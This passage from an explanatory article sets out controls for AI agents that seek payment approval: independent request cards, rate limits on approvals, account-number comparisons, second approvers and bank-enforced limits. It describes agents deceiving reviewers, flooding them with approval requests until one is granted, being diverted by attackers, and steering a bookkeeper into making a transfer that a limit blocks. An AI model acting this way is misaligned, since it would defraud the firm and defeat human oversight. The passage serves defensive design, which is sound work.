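A separate channel, such as the bookkeeper's phone, is useful only if software independent of the agent controls what it displays. In the same experiments, a second device made no measurable difference compared with an independent card on the agent's own computer. A second device should matter more when an attacker controls that computer and can alter the card.

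Software outside the agent should also control the timing of approval requests. Of the seven agent platforms that the researchers could test for this, none limited how many requests an agent could send during a run. Even their own system, which has limits, let floods of requests succeed 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human reviewer. A sensible rule would block an identical request after one refusal and lock the agent out after several, so that it can't get approval by asking repeatedly.

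Independent descriptions can't correct false information from outside. If a criminal has replaced Miller Ltd's account number on an invoice, the card will accurately show the criminal's number, so the bookkeeper needs something to compare it with.

### Making the important fact easy to check

Li and colleagues' alert worked best in tasks where people could check the output quickly. For a payment, the software could display the account number on the request next to the one the firm last used and highlight any difference. The comparison would take seconds. The software would have to take the earlier number from a record that the agent can't edit, because otherwise a diverted agent could change both numbers.

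When the account is new, the bookkeeper should call the supplier on a number the firm already had. Asking the agent whether the change is genuine doesn't verify it, because the agent will probably consult the same email. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes a similar mistake in a security exercise, where two AI agents correctly distrusted a message but then asked the possibly compromised account to confirm that the message was genuine.

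Making facts easy to verify helps against all three kinds of agent. It corrects an overconfident agent, exposes a diverted one, and makes it harder for a deceptive one to invent facts. Deception was the most effective tactic in Smith and colleagues' experiment. But someone has to know in advance which facts matter. Software can compare account numbers for every payment, but it can't easily check whether Miller & Sons did the work.

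### A second approver

Many firms already require two people to approve a large payment. No experiment seems to have tested whether this helps when an AI agent makes the request, so the case for it is based on reasoning.

If each person catches a share *c* of the dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch

1 − (1 − *c*)².

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers with a conventional prompt caught 45% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refused 8.3% of the legitimate ones. Two such reviewers would catch about 70% and wrongly refuse about 16%. One volunteer with the ledger did slightly better on both counts, catching 75.8% and wrongly refusing 14.2%. On these figures, a firm would gain more from improving what one reviewer sees than from adding a second reviewer with the conventional prompt.

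Real reviewers' mistakes also aren't independent. If the bookkeeper and the owner read the same false explanation, they will tend to miss the same attack. Each may take less care because the other is checking. In the worst case, the second approval adds delay but no protection, and it may make everyone more confident in a wrong payment.

The firm can make the two decisions more independent by giving the reviewers different evidence. The bookkeeper could compare the request with the invoice, while the owner sees only the payee, the amount and the firm's own supplier record. The owner shouldn't chat with the agent, or see its explanation or the bookkeeper's answer before deciding. Then, if the agent or an attacker has persuaded the bookkeeper, the owner still hasn't heard the argument.

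### Limits that no approval can lift

All these defenses still leave a decision that somebody can influence. A limit that no approval can lift removes that decision. For example, the firm could have its bank refuse any payment by the agent above €5,000 a week, or any payment to an account that the firm added less than three days ago. The bookkeeper then couldn't grant an exception even if the agent gave her an excellent reason for one.

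Such limits also help when an agent changes its plan during a task, because the new plan may come with a new and convincing reason to cross a boundary, whether the agent is overconfident, diverted or deceptive. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping boundaries in place when the plan changes.

The main drawback is that a fixed limit also blocks legitimate work. In Yan's experiment, even the few "never" rules people set stopped some actions that the tasks required. The firm therefore needs a way to change its limits, but it should make changes at the bank, outside any conversation with the agent, and after a waiting period, because otherwise the limit is just another approval dialog.

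A limit on the agent alone also leaves a gap, because an agent that can't pay the new account can suggest that the bookkeeper make the transfer herself. It might do so to be helpful, or because an attacker has diverted it to get the money. Most European transfer fraud already works by persuading account holders to pay. For the largest risks, the bank should therefore apply the limit to the firm's account, whoever makes the payment.
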